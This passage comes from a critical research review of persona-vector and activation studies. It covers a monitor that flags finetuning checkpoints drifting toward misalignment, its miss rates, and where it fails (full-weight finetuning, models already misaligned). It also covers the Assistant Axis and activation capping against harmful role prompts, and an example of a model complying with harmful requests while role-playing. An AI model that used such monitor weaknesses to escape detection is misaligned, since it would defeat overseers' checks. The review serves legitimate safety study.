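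The "evil" vector flagged nearly all dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. The profile did much better with a random forest, which can learn thresholds and combinations of traits. With a linear regression, it ranked checkpoints no better than the "evil" vector. The profile's advantage therefore depends on learning how the traits combine, not just on measuring more of them.

The controls show that the choice of directions matters. The same random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. Nghiem and colleagues also trained each model separately on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports, so that only the content of the answers differed. Training on the safe answers still moved two of the models about 65% and 72% as far as training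 on the dangerous ones. Across the four models, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after safe training and reached 7% to 26% after dangerous training. On these runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

This is the best controlled of the training comparisons, but it validates the warning signal without showing that the seven traits measure what their names suggest. The traits that contributed most to the prediction differed from model to model, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven as separate measurements. The monitor fired before the behaviour crossed the threshold in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It fired at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

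The researchers did not recompute the trait directions after finetuning, so part of each shift may reflect a change in the scale. Some of their tests suggest that the same shift can mean different things. The monitor missed over a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and it became unreliable on models that were already misaligned before training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a 2026 audit of two models with persona vectors, also does not establish whether its map of traits still applies after finetuning.

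Finetuning also has effects unrelated to the trait in the data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in turn and had a language model score the resulting behavior on all 24. They found both trait-specific effects and changes that recurred whichever trait they targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, the recurring changes moved the model back towards its pretrained version. A higher "evil" score after finetuning could therefore partly reflect a loss of post-training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that narrow finetuning moves activations in much the same directions on unrelated prompts.

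To separate a trait from general drift, researchers need a control model that has had the same kind of training without the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher model that has a trait with a control student whose teacher had neutral instructions. The similarity between the change in the first student's activations and the teacher's trait vector rose steadily during training. The similarity for the control student stayed at about 0.1.

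### Persona vectors during pretraining

A model's scales might change even more during pretraining, when it learns nearly everything it knows. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous" at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The cosine rose steadily, mostly early on. The early vectors could still steer the post-trained model towards the same traits.

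The directions may have changed less than a cosine of 0.3 suggests, because the earliest checkpoints produced few usable responses, and vectors from small samples differ even when the model has not changed. A split-half ceiling at each checkpoint would show how much of the difference is sampling error.

The fact that steering transfers does not show that the scale stayed the same either, because vectors that steer equally well can give different readings. If the cosine similarity between the early and late directions really is 0.3, a fixed vector from one end of pretraining would measure the trait poorly at the other.

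Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used vectors from pretraining to steer the model after each stage of post-training. Training on example conversations weakened the steering effect only for "impolite". The effects for "evil" and "sycophantic" dropped at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. They interpret the drop as suppression of the traits, but it might also occur if a trait's direction had changed and the old vector no longer matched it. Comparing the old vector's effect with that of a vector extracted after each stage would distinguish the two explanations.

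### The Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues measured one trait at a time, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the main ways in which a model's characters differ. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per character. A judge model removed responses that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest.

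They computed the principal components of these character vectors. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as the bard to professional ones such as the reviewer and the analyst, and its ordering of the characters correlated above 0.92 between models. The model's default behaviour lay near the professional end of this component and towards the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* directly:

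$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}},$$

where the first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average over characters that it plays fully. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

To see how readings change over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The readings stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models and with three different simulated users.

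Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", but their analysis suggests that readings depend more on the latest user message than on a gradual slide away from the model's usual character. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous turn. Readings can also recover. In one conversation, Qwen began far from the Assistant end because it was playing a broker of insider information. Requests for ordinary explanations brought it back into the normal range, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs. It had complied with earlier harmful requests in every run.

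The model and the axis stayed the same across subjects, and no special instructions were given, but the wording of the replies changed. Each reading is an average over every token of a reply, and a reply about grief uses different words from one about code. The axis comes from contrasting ordinary answers with answers in the voices of bards and ghosts, so it may partly measure style. Running static word embeddings through the same procedure would show how much vocabulary contributes. Asking the same small coding question after one turn and after fifteen would test for drift more directly, since any lasting change should still show up in the reply.

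Style alone is unlikely to explain what happens when researchers intervene. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to claim a human past or an invented name. Lu and colleagues also prevented readings from falling below a threshold $\tau$ by changing the activation to

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0),$$

with $v$ scaled to length 1. If the projection is at least $\tau$, nothing changes, and otherwise it becomes exactly $\tau$. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of ability. The axis therefore affects behaviour, but a low reading isn't a measure of harm. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon made harmful answers much more common.

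### Mental-health messages in six versions

Studies of framing leave the model's weights unchanged, so any difference must come from the prompt. In the mental-health study by Bedoui and colleagues, framing strongly affected how often the seven models interpreted the user's state beyond what was in the message. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, an appendix lists the rate of interpretive replies as 0.35 for the plain version and 0.96 for the version written like a clinical record. The main text gives 0.63 for the clinical version, but that figure may be the size of the increase.

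The six versions describe the same general situation but differ in some of its content. In the paper's example, the plain message is from someone who feels "emotionally unsettled", while the clinical record is someone else's description of a patient. A third version, meant to stress risk, adds a worry about relationships and daily life, which is new information about the user. The smallest change in this example only added "In a mental health support setting" to the start of the message, and this framing had no significant effect on the replies overall. It serves as a rough control because it shows that extra words alone do not make replies more interpretive.

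The classifier that used only the words of the prompts predicted the type of reply with an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.94, better than the activation probes did on an unseen framing. However, the word classifier seems to have been trained on examples of every framing, so the comparison is not quite fair. Testing it on an unseen framing too would show whether the activations contain predictive information that the words don't.

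Another problem is that the researchers took the activations at the end of each reply, after the model had written the text that determined the label. The probes may simply be detecting that the reply is interpretive. Activations from the last token of the prompt would be better evidence that the framing had put the model into a different state before it answered.

### Choosing the right answer or eliminating the wrong ones

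Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, used a much narrower contrast. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B multiple-choice questions and asked for either the correct option or the incorrect ones. The question, the options and the answer key stayed the same. The researchers padded the instructions to equal length and ended each prompt with an extra token that had never appeared in the models' training, so that they could compare both framings at the same position.

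At this token, the activations for the two framings were mixed together in early layers and clearly separate in middle ones. While the model processed a prompt asking for the correct option, Gao and colleagues replaced the token's middle-layer activations with those from the prompt asking for the incorrect options, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after the swap. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both framings, as a percentage of those answered correctly under at least one.

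| Model and questions | Asked for the correct option | Asked for the incorrect options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 17 general subjects | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medicine in Chinese | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, 17 general subjects | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medicine in Chinese | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

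The swap changed the answers, which shows that the activations at this token can affect them. Adding the token without a swap barely changed accuracy on the medical questions. Replacing its activations with zeros or random numbers changed the wording of the responses much more than the swap did, so the effect also depends on what replaces the activations.

It is less clear that the swap transfers a "support" or "elimination" state. If it did, each prompt should perform more like the other. On the general subjects, GLM scored 66.5% when asked for the correct option and 68.7% when asked for the incorrect ones. Giving the incorrect-options prompt the activations from the correct-option prompt raised its score to 72.4%, higher than either prompt alone. The model may instead benefit from combining two readings of the same question, since the other tokens still carry the original framing. Gao and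 colleagues found that the swap differs from combining the answers to the two prompts, but mixing activations inside the model could help in a way that combining answers does not.

Part of the increase in overlap also follows from the higher accuracy. If success under the two framings were independent, with accuracy $p$ under each, the overlap would be $p/(2-p)$, which rises from 0.52 to 0.55 as $p$ rises from 0.68 to 0.71.

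The framings also differ in whether they call for one option or several. Activations just before an answer tend to reflect that answer, so the separation between the framings may reflect the number of options the model is about to name rather than a different way of reasoning. The main experiments do not include a swap between two wordings of the same framing. If that swap raised accuracy just as much, the gain would not come from the contrast between supporting and eliminating.
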